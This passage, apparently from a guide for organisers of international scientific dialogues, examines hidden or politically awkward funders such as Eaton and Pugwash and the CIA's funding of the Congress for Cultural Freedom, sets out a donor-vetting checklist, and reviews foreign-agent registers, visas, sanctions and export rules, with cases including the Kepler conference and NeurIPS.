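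The committee met again in London on 10 September, after Rotblat had postponed the Moscow conference until the American election was over. Eaton was thinking of bringing his wife, Royon and his press officer. The committee agreed that the invitation list would separate participants from honorary guests, and that nobody would issue publicity without consulting the committee. Topchiev had suggested both rules. They were well designed because they applied to everyone, which gave Eaton less reason to take offence. The plan was to introduce them quietly when the conference opened.

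Three days later a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet next in Moscow. The committee's three American members, Harrison Brown, Bentley Glass and Rabinowitch, decided not to wait and sent the newspapers their letter, in which they also defended the choice of Moscow. In the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted, they thanked Eaton for paying for three of the five conferences without trying to influence their composition, programme or conclusions. They explained that he had become politically controversial and that his "exclusive support" might place the scientists "in the wrong light". They had declined even secretarial help from him for the Moscow meeting. He could come as a guest, but not as "a sponsor or active participant".

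They correctly wrote that most of the funds for Kitzbühel had come from other individuals and foundations, which fits the 58%. But they did not mention the Austrian public money or Royon's back office there. The letter was meant to show that no single backer controlled the conferences, and including the whole budget would have strengthened that case.

In Moscow the American scientists relied on Soviet press censors to keep Eaton, an American donor, from talking to the press. The Soviet hosts enforced the publicity rules with the censors' help, and Eaton finally stayed quiet.

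### Necessary distance, or a history rewritten

The American members believed that Eaton's support was discrediting them with the people they most needed to reach. Rabinowitch had explained why in a letter to Rotblat in May 1959. He wrote that Pugwash could ignore suspicions about its respectability if it wanted to rouse scientists and the public, but that it needed the trust of the "establishments" if it wanted to be an indirect channel between governments. Kennedy's adviser Wiesner told the September 1960 meeting that Americans had been working for two years to get their government to support Pugwash, and that such support now seemed possible.

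Later events appear to support the Americans. The Moscow conference brought future Kennedy advisers together with Soviet scientists, and Sachse credits those contacts with helping to sustain the effort that led to the 1963 test ban treaty. In her view, this was possible only on the conditions the Americans had insisted on. That is hard to verify, because Kennedy's victory came in the same weeks and may have mattered far more. The break didn't end the attacks, since a Senate staff report still used Eaton against Pugwash the next year.

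The other reading, which is kinder to Eaton, is that the scientists' leaders disagreed with his politics and then wrote him out of the conferences' history. His retreats were older than the conferences, and he saw the 1957 meeting as one more in his own series. He wanted philosophers, educators and business leaders to take part, as well as scientists. The family atmosphere of the early conferences, with closed sessions indoors and boating and croquet outside, owed a good deal to the way he already ran the lodge. In June 1960 the committee agreed to correct the impression that he was the founder by having a true history of Pugwash written. The official history that Rotblat published in 1962 traced the conferences to the scientists' own movement and limited Eaton's role to paying and hosting.

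Smaller omissions support the same conclusion. Rotblat's later account of the Vienna meeting mentions the Eatons as guests and acknowledges their support, but leaves out Eaton's speech. The official list of participants omits Royon, although it includes some observers and important staff. Sachse, who is not a supporter of Eaton, also finds that American anti-communism heavily influenced how the three Americans described the problem. Topchiev and Skobel'tsyn thought a competent press officer could have dealt with the problem.

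The two readings are compatible. Eaton blurred a separation that Russell and Rotblat had insisted on in 1957, and a committee has reason to complain when its funder publicly discusses its private meetings. But Rabinowitch had seen the problem within months of the first conference, and the committee still kept the name and the secretary and returned to the lodge in 1959. It finally acted because of an American election campaign. A written agreement in 1957 on who could speak for the conferences would have given the committee grounds to object early without judging Eaton's politics.

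Sachse reports that once the British Foreign Office was convinced that Pugwash was useful, it tried to influence who was in the British delegation and what they would say. The scientists had dropped a funder who, on their own evidence, had never interfered with the content, and had moved closer to a government that tried to influence it.

### The price of the break

Pugwash was short of money for years afterwards. According to Karnofsky's account of the American group's finances, its leaders thought in 1963 that they needed $50,000 a year, but in most years they managed on about half of that. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500.

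By October 1965 it had received about $27,800 and spent about $15,400, leaving $12,400. It could count on another $5,000 from a foundation, for a total of $17,400, but it expected further costs of $26,450, which left it about $9,000 short. Eaton's 1958 gift of $10,000 towards American travel would have covered that shortfall.

The shortage of money also kept some scientists from attending the conferences, especially those from remote countries, because national groups had to pay for their own scientists' travel. For years the central organisation could not afford a proper office in London.

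Dropping Eaton did not cause all of this. The organisers had failed to raise the money for India before they took any money from him, and in 1958 they had struggled to raise $14,000 from everyone else. The Americans had also argued that his name was putting off other sponsors. Shortly before the June 1960 meeting, the Ford Foundation had refused to help, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed that Eaton was already paying enough. Ford began to give substantial support in 1965 and 1966, at one point about $20,000 a year. If dropping Eaton made that support possible, it took about five years to do so.

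Conveners today may have more freedom to refuse a donor. Karnofsky estimates that the $50,000 of 1963 would be very roughly $500,000 in 2019 dollars, and finds it hard to imagine an influential series of conferences between top scientists struggling to raise that much now. A forum with several willing donors can afford to drop one who talks too much, whereas Pugwash repeatedly had to consider whether it could afford to drop Eaton.

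Pugwash never entirely broke with Eaton. When he wanted to attend a conference in India in 1963, Rabinowitch told Rotblat that Eaton would be disruptive but had a right to come because he had given so much. Rabinowitch suggested inviting him for only the last few days. In 1966 Eaton wrote to the American group to complain that aggressive anti-communists, some of them connected with the CIA, were gaining influence at the conferences. The physicist Bernard Feld, who raised the group's money, thought this absurd, according to Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse. The next year John Voss of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, who was raising funds for a conference at Ronneby, Sweden, asked Feld whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables". Apparently Eaton was not, because Voss asked him for $10,000.

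## Funders whose state backing is hidden or indirect

In April 1966, the year Eaton complained about the CIA and Pugwash, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been funding an international body that brought together intellectuals, including scientists. The report made Eaton's suspicion look much less eccentric, though it didn't show that he was right about Pugwash.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

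Anti-communist intellectuals founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom in West Berlin in June 1950. At its height it was active in 35 countries and published more than twenty magazines. Michael Josselson, its executive secretary, channelled CIA money into it for seventeen years, according to *The Congress for Cultural Freedom, Minerva, and the Quest for Instituting* (Aronova 2012).

The CIA funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom by giving money to American foundations, which made grants to the Congress as if the money were their own. A foundation or company that does this is a conduit funder. The best known was the Farfield Foundation in New York. Its president, Julius Fleischmann, was the heir to a yeast and gin fortune and a patron of the ballet. To anyone who looked him up, his wealth and interest in culture would have seemed enough to explain the grants.

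In July 1953 the Congress held a meeting in Hamburg on science and freedom. The physicist Alexander Weissberg, who had been imprisoned under Stalin, persuaded the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi to chair its committee on the subject and help organise the meeting. In his opening address Polanyi compared science to a free market, because independent researchers coordinate their work without a central plan. The sociologist Edward Shils commented that this left the proper relation between science and the state unclear, and that nobody at Hamburg had found a satisfactory way for governments to support science. Neither the address nor the comment mentioned that a government was supporting the Congress.

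Polanyi had been defending his opinions since the 1940s through his own Society for Freedom in Science, and did not get them from the CIA. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* makes the broader point that the agency promoted and manipulated views that already existed on the anti-Stalinist left. This makes hidden funding hard to detect from what people say at a meeting, because a sponsor who agrees with a speaker can pay for the venue without telling him what to say. The sponsor still affects who gets a hearing, even though everyone in the room may be sincere.

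Aronova writes that the Congress's seminars also had an unstated goal, which was to become a source of independent expertise for policymakers. The seminars often began with two commissioned papers that took opposite sides. An official who received advice from them could have checked the arguments, but would have been wrong to believe that the advice was independent.

### Who knew, and what exposure did

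The CIA chose whom to tell about its role and vetted them first. A declassified CIA history in the National Archives describes how the agency's security staff cleared the philosopher Sidney Hook, a leading member of the Congress's American affiliate. Josselson and Cord Meyer, a CIA officer, then went to New York to brief him on the agency's interest. Hook agreed with them that the affiliate should avoid controversy and limit itself to "an occasional dignified comment" on academic or cultural freedom. Melvin Lasky, who edited the Congress's magazine *Encounter* from 1958, later admitted that he too had known where the money came from before the press did.

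Outsiders found the conduits partly through tax records. In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, disclosed that the CIA had passed money through one of them, the J. M. Kaplan Fund. Reporters followed similar trails to other recipients, and the *New York Times* named the Congress among them in 1966. That year the CIA arranged what its *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950* calls "an amicable separation", and the Ford Foundation took over the funding. The full story came out in 1967, when Josselson admitted what he had done. The Congress's members then had to answer for the CIA's money, although it had already stopped.

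The people who had not known about the CIA funding suffered most. After the first reports, the poet Stephen Spender, who had co-founded *Encounter*, signed a public letter with Lasky and another former editor denying that they knew of any indirect CIA support. Spender was telling the truth, but he had unwittingly lent his reputation to Lasky's denial. He and his fellow editor Frank Kermode resigned in 1967. A hidden funder can use honest participants this way because they will vouch for the organisation and people will believe them.

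The Congress survived the exposure under a new name until 1979. In its own history of the project it had sponsored, the CIA calls the exposure embarrassing but maintains that the Congress weakened communism's appeal to intellectuals. *Minerva*, the science policy journal that the Congress started and Shils edited, also outlived the scandal and published Aronova's history of it in 2012.

The screening questions that exposed Moscow's control of the World Peace Council would have worked on the Congress too, but few people had a motive to ask them. Its members were mostly anti-communists who were wary of Soviet money. A convener who looks only for a rival state's influence will tend to miss influence from their own government or its allies.

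### The China-United States Exchange Foundation

The China-United States Exchange Foundation is a harder case because its name, location and founder are public, but who backs it is disputed. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive, founded it there in 2008. He was then a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Communist Party maintains relations with non-members. The foundation has funded American institutions, including the School of Advanced International Studies at Johns Hopkins University, and backed unofficial dialogues such as the Sanya Initiative, where retired Chinese and American military officers meet.

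SOFREP's *UT Austin rejects communist influence* quotes the foundation's description of its mission as "facilitating open and constructive exchange" among policymakers, academics and others. The foundation's spokesman said private donors supported it and it was not an agent of the government. A director at Johns Hopkins whose programme had taken its money said there were "absolutely no conditions or limitations". Both statements appear in The Texas Tribune's *After Cruz raises worries about "propaganda," UT says it won't accept money* (2018), which gives the fullest account of how one university turned the foundation down.

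The University of Texas at Austin opened a China Public Policy Center in August 2017. Its director, David Firestein, a former American diplomat, proposed taking the foundation's money. He had worked with the foundation before, according to The Daily Texan's *China policy center declines funding from group tied to Chinese Communist Party* (2018). The foundation co-hosted the centre's first event that November. Professors argued about it by email in December, and one complained that the event had been full of propaganda and had upset students. On 2 January 2018 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the university's president, Gregory Fenves, calling the foundation "pseudo-philanthropic" and warning that it would compromise the centre's credibility.

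Fenves replied ten days later that the university would not take the foundation's money for travel, student exchanges or anything else. He had spent two months reading reports about the foundation and had consulted professors and US intelligence officials. He said he had decided before Cruz wrote not to use the foundation's money for the centre's programmes. He cited possible conflicts of interest and limits on academic freedom.

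Fenves did not claim that the foundation had tried to dictate any research, and the university declined to say more than his letter did. The decision still looks reasonable for a new centre that studied policy towards China, because readers would have questioned anything favourable it published and Fenves expected to find other donors. The decision is weaker as evidence about the foundation. Tung's office was a good reason to ask who the private donors were, but it does not establish that the party chose the grants. Fenves also relied partly on American intelligence officials, who had their own government's interests in mind and whose information outsiders could not examine.

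BLJ Worldwide, a public relations firm that the foundation hired, registered in the United States as a foreign agent and named the foundation as its "foreign principal", the foreign party on whose behalf an agent acts. A foreign principal can be a government, a company or a private person. The filing therefore confirms that the foundation paid for influence in the United States, but it does not contradict the spokesman's claim that the foundation is private.

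A dialogue might reasonably decide differently from the university. If a Chinese foundation and an American one openly split the costs of a meeting between Chinese and American experts equally, readers can allow for the possible influence of both. A policy centre that publishes under its own name has no second funder to balance the first in this way.

### Checking a donor, step by step

Someone other than the person who proposes a donor should clear it, particularly if the proposer, like Firestein, has worked with the donor before. That person can take the following questions in order, since the early ones take little effort to answer and may be enough to decide.

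1. *Legal identity.* Which body will sign the agreement, where did it register, and who are its directors? Company and charity registers usually answer this. The convener should make sure that the body in the register is the one that will pay, because a foundation may have branches with similar names in several countries.

2. *Ultimate source of wealth.* Who made the money, and how did the donor get it? This matters most, and public records are at their worst here. In the United States a private foundation's annual tax return lists its grants and larger contributors, but other charities can keep donors' names out of the public copy. In Hong Kong most companies have had to keep a register of the people who control them since 2018. Law enforcement officers may inspect it, but the companies do not have to send the details to the public registry, according to the Financial Services and the Treasury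 Bureau's *Strengthening Hong Kong's Status as an International Asset and Wealth Management Centre* (2026), a consultation on tightening the rules. Even a perfect register of owners would not name the people who give to a charity. The convener has to ask for audited accounts and a list of major donors, and see whether the income is plausible. A refusal is informative, although some donors have honest reasons for privacy.

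3. *State offices held.* Do the founder, directors or main donors hold posts in a government, ruling party, army or official advisory body, or did they until recently? Official websites, membership lists and old newspapers answer this fairly well for open posts such as Tung's. No public record lists secret ones, and Josselson's tie to the CIA would not have appeared anywhere. The convener should apply the question equally to donors from friendly countries.

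4. *Conditions attached.* What does the donor expect in return? The grant agreement shows the written conditions, but it is rarely public, so the convener should publish the relevant part. Unwritten expectations leave no record at all. It helps to ask previous recipients whether the donor ever suggested a speaker, objected to a topic or asked to see a draft, and whether a grant stopped after a disagreement.

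5. *Share of the budget.* What would the dialogue have to cancel if the donor withdrew next month? The convener's own accounts give the percentage but, as with Eaton's travel money in 1958, not the effect of losing it. Several donors may also share one source, as when two foundations pass on the same government's money, and the convener should then count them as one.

6. *Route of payment.* Does the money come from the donor's own account, in the donor's own country, in the amount agreed? Bank records answer this, but only the parties see them. A payment through an intermediary is a reason to ask why, and many intermediaries exist for dull tax reasons. If a foundation is merely passing a grant on, the convener should ask where that year's money came from and repeat the second and third questions for whoever supplied it. The Congress's grants would have looked normal at the last step, because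 a real American foundation had made them.

7. *Right to refuse or return money.* Can the convener turn down a later instalment, send back what is unspent and name the donor publicly? Only the contract settles this. It should also contain a signed statement that the donor is not passing on a government's money, or a description of the government if it is. The right to return money is worth little to a forum that has already spent it, so a small reserve is part of the safeguard.

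This check probably would not have caught the CIA at first. Farfield had a legal identity and a wealthy president, and it could have signed an agreement with no conditions. The second question was the most likely to reveal the CIA's backing, if somebody had asked to see Farfield's income and compared it with what Fleischmann was giving. The CIA could have prepared a false answer to that too. But a false answer in writing, which Spender did not have, would have allowed an honest convener to end the arrangement as soon as doubts arose and to prove later that he had asked.

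### The American register of foreign agents

Foreign-influence registers are the only public records meant specifically for this problem. The oldest still in use comes from the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda. The law requires people to register with the Justice Department and file public reports if they carry out certain activities in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. These activities include trying to influence American policy or the public's view of it, and collecting or handing out money for the principal, as Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains. The provision on money is directly relevant to conduit funders, because the Justice Department holds that paying out funds on behalf of a foreign entity can make someone its agent, according to Morrison Foerster's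 *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*.

Section 3(e) of the Act exempts people who engage only in "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" or the fine arts. Under the department's regulations, anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal is not exempt. The Act defines those activities broadly enough to include trying to change the public's mind about foreign policy. A physicist who explains warhead verification at a workshop is clearly exempt, but he probably loses the exemption if a foreign foundation pays him and asks him to urge Congress to adopt a treaty.

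A dialogue that ends with a public statement to governments is close to this line. However, only an agent needs an exemption, and a scientist who gives their own opinion at a foreign-funded meeting is not acting at the funder's request merely because the funder likes the opinion. The convener can protect participants by keeping the funder away from the text and any later lobbying, and should take legal advice if the funder has asked for either.

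In July 2024, US prosecutors charged Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst who had worked at think tanks, with acting for a South Korean intelligence officer without registering. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), the indictment alleges that she promoted policy positions in articles and interviews at his direction, gave his colleagues non-public information and arranged access to American officials. Terry asked the court to dismiss the charges, with argument due in January 2026. These are allegations, and they concern a US ally. If they are true, a convener who searched the US register of foreign agents before inviting her would not have found her, because she had not registered.

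American enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has changed direction several times. Prosecutors brought more FARA cases in recent years than in the preceding half century, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026). In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal enforcement to conduct resembling traditional espionage. In August 2026 it announced that it was considering a final version of rules proposed in January 2025 and would adopt "many, but not all" of the proposals. The department set no date and promised wider use of exemptions on which corporations and law firms rely, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Those exemptions will seldom help a scientific forum. *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs* (Izant and Turgeon, 2026) reports that on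 16 September the department publicly warned unregistered agents that they faced civil or criminal liability. In late November, *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still described the changes as likely.

The lawyers Danilewitz, Chakravarty and Burdette (2026), in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, expect more scrutiny of academic institutions and think tanks that benefit from foreign sources. They sell advice on the subject, which may bias their forecast, but a forum with foreign donors would be unwise to assume that the 2025 policy will last.

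### The British scheme, and what it leaves out

The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025 and has two tiers. Under the political influence tier, anyone whom a foreign power directs to influence British elections, ministers, legislators or parties must register the arrangement within 28 days. The enhanced tier covers a much wider range of activities, including research and conferences, but only for states and bodies that ministers have specified. Arrangements under this tier must be registered within ten days and before the activity starts. The maximum prison sentence is two years under the political influence tier and five years under the enhanced tier. According to the University of Oxford's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)*, the states specified at the start were Russia and Iran, so the enhanced tier did not then cover China.

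Whether an arrangement must be registered depends on "direction", which the Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025) interprets broadly. Direction can be an instruction, a payment with conditions, a threat, or a request accompanied by a promise of future opportunities. In one example, an academic has to register because he agrees to do research for a specified ministry in return for a chance to sell his book at its conference. The definition is useful to conveners in any country because it covers informal bargains that a grant agreement leaves out.

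The guidance also covers workshops. Suppose a foreign agriculture ministry commissions a university to study tariffs and to use the results to influence British policy. The university must register if one of its academics makes the case for lower tariffs to senior civil servants. If the ministry commissions only the research, and the academic discusses it with other academics and industry experts, the university does not have to register under the political influence tier. So a paper that would not require registration at a Track II meeting may require it at a Track 1.5 meeting, because officials are invited. Researchers with complete discretion over their conclusions do not have to register under that tier, even if a foreign government paid for the work.

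For somebody checking a donor, the gaps are large:

- A gift from a specified government needs no registration if the recipient may use it freely. Nor does money for a project that was going ahead anyway, provided the money doesn't affect how the project is carried out.
- State ownership does not make a university or laboratory a foreign power. A British institute can take a grant with conditions from a university that a specified state controls, and need not register it if ministers have not specified the university itself and the state is not involved in the grant.
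- An arrangement to which a British government department is a party is exempt.
- The public register omits enhanced-tier entries unless they concern political influence, and officials can withhold others for reasons such as safety.

The third gap matters because a meeting financed jointly by the British government and a foreign one may need disclosure more than most, and the convener will have to provide it himself.

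The public register had eleven entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). He said an annual report with totals for both tiers would follow as soon as practicable after 30 June. Eleven entries may mean that little registrable influence takes place in Britain, that people do not know the rules, or that those who need watching do not register. The number alone is not enough to tell which, so finding no entry for a donor should hardly change a convener's opinion of that donor.

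If a specified state has directed a visiting foreign academic to carry out activities in Britain, the host university should check that the academic has registered. The university commits no offence if it had no way of knowing. The sensible precaution is to ask about this in the invitation and keep the answer.

Canada's register opened on 4 August 2026. Global News' *Canada's foreign influence registry is now active. Here's how it works* reports that people must register within 14 days if they agree with a foreign principal to influence a political or governmental process. The principal may be a state or a foreign organisation, and the activities covered include providing money or the use of facilities. A forum that meets in Washington, London and Toronto may therefore have to ask the same donor different legal questions in each city.

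None of the three registers would have reliably revealed the CIA's funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom. In the United States the CIA was not a foreign principal, so its grants to American foundations would have been outside FARA. In Britain today the CIA would count as part of a foreign power, but money that *Encounter*'s editors could spend as they liked would still need no registration, because the British scheme applies to activity that a foreign power directs, and the CIA mostly chose people it did not need to direct.

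## Visas, sanctions and research-security rules: the screening that governments impose

Foreign-influence registers leave the convener free to decide whom to invite, but governments use visas, sanctions, research-funding rules and exit permits to decide whether an invited scientist can come, who may pay for the trip and what other participants may tell the scientist there. A convener can't overrule these decisions, but can choose a venue, date and format to which fewer restrictions apply.

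### A late visa, and a question nobody asked

In the summer of 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat was due to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, and at the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. American officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel. Magat told Rabinowitch he suspected that the delay was linked to the United States' refusal to give him a visa in 1952 because of what he called his "pacifist activities". He wondered whether it was "proper" to hold international conferences in the United States if specialists like him might not get in. Rubinson describes the case in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse.

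A delay is harder to deal with than a refusal, because the convener has no decision to appeal and no official reason to publish. Magat could only guess at the cause of the delay.

After its 1961 meeting at Stowe, Pugwash did not meet in the United States again until 1970. Visas may have been one reason for the gap, but the American group was also short of money for most of those years. Meeting in another Western country did not always help, since East German scientists had trouble attending conferences in NATO countries.

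Nobody tested Eaton's claim that the State Department would have kept Chinese physicists out, and it may well be true. The American committee members' reply, in the letter that FAS reprinted, dealt only with the committee's motives for choosing Moscow.

Gordon Barrett, who used Chinese foreign ministry files for his chapter of Kraft and Sachse, found that by early September 1960 officials in Beijing had already turned against attending future conferences. They thought that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash. They sent a delegation to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of cooperation with the Soviet Union, and afterwards they left the committee's invitations unanswered. No Chinese delegation came to a Pugwash conference again until 1985. When the Americans hosted in 1961, it therefore hardly mattered whether the State Department would have granted Chinese scientists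 visas. Conveners should check both governments' positions before attributing a country's absence to the host's visa decisions.

Some Pugwash scientists tried to get round the problem by using third countries. In the mid-1960s Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to open a channel to China through Ghana, with help from the Oxford chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who knew people in both countries. Barrett writes that such informal efforts came close to succeeding in 1965, and that committee members were willing to leave the Pugwash name off the meetings. In 1966 another MIT professor, Y. T. Li, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld liked the idea and suggested France, Denmark, Romania or Canada as hosts, but he expected the US government to oppose it, which he thought would put off the Ford and Rockefeller foundations. Meeting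 in a third country solves the visa problem, but a participant's own government can still object and nervous funders can still stay away.

### The Kepler conference

In 2013 NASA turned six Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, then reversed the decision. The law its staff had cited did not require the exclusion.

The law was the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's budget. Frank Wolf, a Virginia congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, got it passed in 2011, and Congress has renewed it in later spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute a bilateral policy", programme or contract with China, as quoted in PBS's *Boycott planned over Chinese nationals banned from NASA conference* (2013). A further provision extends the limit to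 hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. The clause therefore applies to dealings between the two governments and to visitors who represent the Chinese government.

In March 2013 Wolf raised the case of a Chinese contractor at NASA's Langley centre, arrested as he tried to leave the country. His computer turned out to hold nothing sensitive. Physics Today recounts that NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, nevertheless stopped issuing new credentials to people from certain countries, at Wolf's urging, while the agency reviewed its background checks. This policy was NASA's own, separate from the law, and covered citizens of eight countries.

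The Second Kepler Science Conference was due to open on 4 November at NASA's Ames centre in California. In late September, while finishing the agenda, its scientific committee learned that six preregistered Chinese colleagues were legally barred from attending. According to SpaceRef's *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee*, the members called the consequences of the law "deplorable" and indicated that they had not known of the risk when they began planning the conference.

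Two conflicting explanations for the refusals circulated. Registration staff at Ames wrongly believed that Bolden's halt on credentials was still in force, but the refusal letters cited Wolf's law, as Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013) points out. A Kepler specialist at Ames went further and wrongly claimed in an email that the law, which limited bilateral projects, forbade NASA to host "any citizens of the People's Republic of China" at a conference on its premises.

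Several prominent American astronomers said they would stay away. *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate'* (Sheridan, 2013) quotes Geoffrey Marcy of Berkeley as saying he could not in good conscience attend "a meeting that discriminates in this way". He added that its subject, planets trillions of miles away, had no bearing on national security. Debra Fischer of Yale threatened to withdraw her whole team because Ames had refused her postdoctoral researcher, Ji Wang.

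On 8 October Wolf wrote to Bolden that Ames had misread the law. The clause "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral, meetings", he wrote, and does not restrict individual Chinese citizens unless they are acting as official representatives of their government. He asked Bolden to explain to NASA's centres what the law required and what was only NASA policy, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Wolf Disputes Effect of Law on Chinese Participation in Kepler Conference*.

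Bolden answered two days later. He blamed mid-level managers at Ames, who had done "the due diligence they believed appropriate" after a period of significant concern (*Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation*, Bolden, 2013). According to Physics World, he also said they had not consulted headquarters. NASA could do little until the 16-day federal government shutdown then under way ended. On 21 October a co-organiser told AFP that all six could register (Sheridan, 2013). The boycott ended, but the conference was only two weeks away, and according to Fox News the reversal had probably come too late for one student.

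People disagreed about who was to blame. Wolf, not Ames, was right about what the law said. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* argues that he was nevertheless avoiding responsibility, and that NASA scientists had been shying away from Chinese contacts even before the ban. The managers had reason to be nervous, because Wolf controlled much of their budget and had already criticised Ames for letting Chinese visitors attend conferences. A manager might have to answer to Congress for wrongly admitting someone, but would normally face no consequences for wrongly refusing someone. Officials in that position will tend to read any rule broadly.

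The committee could easily have prevented the mistake by asking NASA, before it accepted the venue, who needed clearance, which written rule applied and who had the final say. A government site is a poor place for an international meeting unless somebody senior has answered those questions in writing. The boycott succeeded because the conference needed the boycotters and NASA was legally free to give way. It could not have succeeded against a rule that really did apply.

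### American sanctions and export controls

Several American lists restrict dealings with foreign organisations, and an organiser who confuses them can easily exclude too many people or break the law.

The strictest American sanctions list is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Without a licence, Americans may not do business with or provide services to anyone on it, or any company in which listed parties together own at least half. The ban binds American citizens and organisations wherever they are, so it can affect a forum in London with an American director or an American bank. Congress exempted the exchange of information and ordinary travel. The Treasury has interpreted the information exemption as covering finished material but not work that an American helps to create, so it is safer for an American to listen to a listed person's paper than to edit it.

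An organiser should check guests, their employers and the funders against this list before sending invitations, and again before paying for anything. An employee of a listed company is not automatically under sanctions, but an American may not deal with him as the company's representative. The Track II convention that participants speak only for themselves therefore has some legal weight, but only if they actually do so, which a lawyer should confirm. Separately, American sanctions restrict services to almost anyone who lives in Iran unless an exemption or licence applies.

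The Commerce Department's Entity List limits the goods, software and technology that people may supply to the organisations on it, but it doesn't forbid anyone to meet their staff or hear them speak. The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, but the academy's researchers can still sit on a panel with Americans. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in November it suspended that extension for a year. An organiser planning a meeting for late 2026 or afterwards has to check whether the extension is back in force.

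Export controls also apply to conversation. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Boston, the law treats this as an export to China. Published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Presenting something at a conference that any interested person can attend counts as publishing it.

Most unofficial dialogues are closed, which lets people speak freely but also means that nobody can claim the material became public in the room. Most discussion of AI risk should be unaffected, since talk about policy, published safety methods or the general behaviour of models doesn't normally involve controlled technology. Unpublished details of chip design, however, can be controlled. The organiser can ask speakers to keep to work that they have published or are free to publish, and ask companies to clear their employees'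 slides. Conveners may already want a rule against technical specifics to stop insights spreading, and such a rule also protects the speakers legally.

### NeurIPS and the wrong database

For four days in March 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had a policy of excluding researchers from sanctioned institutions. A foundation in California runs NeurIPS, which is one of the largest AI conferences and attracts tens of thousands of people a year. On 23 March it published a handbook that barred submissions from parties on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN".

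That wording was already broad, because affiliation covers more people than representation does. The handbook also linked to a much larger government database, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii appeared to be shut out, along with their collaborators. Estimates of the number of Chinese entities affected range from dozens in the database, according to The Wire China, to 873 under US sanctions, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times.

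Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation followed the next day. On 27 March NeurIPS apologised and corrected the link and the text, blaming a "miscommunication" between the foundation and its lawyers, as Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports. NeurIPS said it had meant to refer only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but that list, the SDN list, also includes companies and officials from countries under sanctions. NeurIPS still excludes the parties on it.

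On the day the apology appeared, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the main national body for scientists, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said it would not count papers accepted there as representative work in its own evaluations. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. More than three weeks after the correction, The Wire China still described the backlash as spreading through Chinese academia.

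American colleagues protested on behalf of the Chinese researchers excluded from the Kepler conference, who were able to attend once NASA relented. At NeurIPS, the protest came from organisations that also pay for travel and judge careers in China, and they had their own reasons to continue it. An American organiser's mistake had given CAST grounds to impose its own exclusionary measures, which fell mainly on Chinese researchers. They lost funding and credit for attending a conference that would now accept most of them.

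The foundation could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the new wording excluded two or three well-known Chinese contributors. Tsinghua University had just overtaken Google as the conference's largest contributor, so a problem with Chinese submissions was bound to attract attention.

NeurIPS will meet in Sydney in December, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Someone who cannot get a visa for one of these countries can try another. A dialogue of thirty people would lose much of its point if it were split between sites.

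### Rules attached to research money

The next group of rules applies to participants through their grants. The organiser may have no duties under these rules, but an academic can lose funding by accepting an invitation that breaches them. Governments often revise the rules and their lists, so an organiser should check the current versions when sending invitations.

In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required federal agencies to bar members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from research they fund. These programmes are linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and offer money, titles or other benefits in return for acts such as transferring intellectual property without permission or recruiting colleagues. Researchers must certify that they do not belong to one, and universities must certify that they have told researchers about the rule.

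Attending a conference does not make someone a member of a talent programme, and the Act protects participation in international conferences that exchange scientific information openly. However, the protection does not cover events funded, organised or managed by an institution on certain Defense Department lists. The choice of co-host can therefore matter more to an American professor than the guest list. The organiser can help by checking co-hosts against those lists and by stating in the invitation what it will pay for, and that the guest receives no post or title and owes nothing in return. The professor's university will want to know about any honorary professorship the meeting offers, even as a courtesy.

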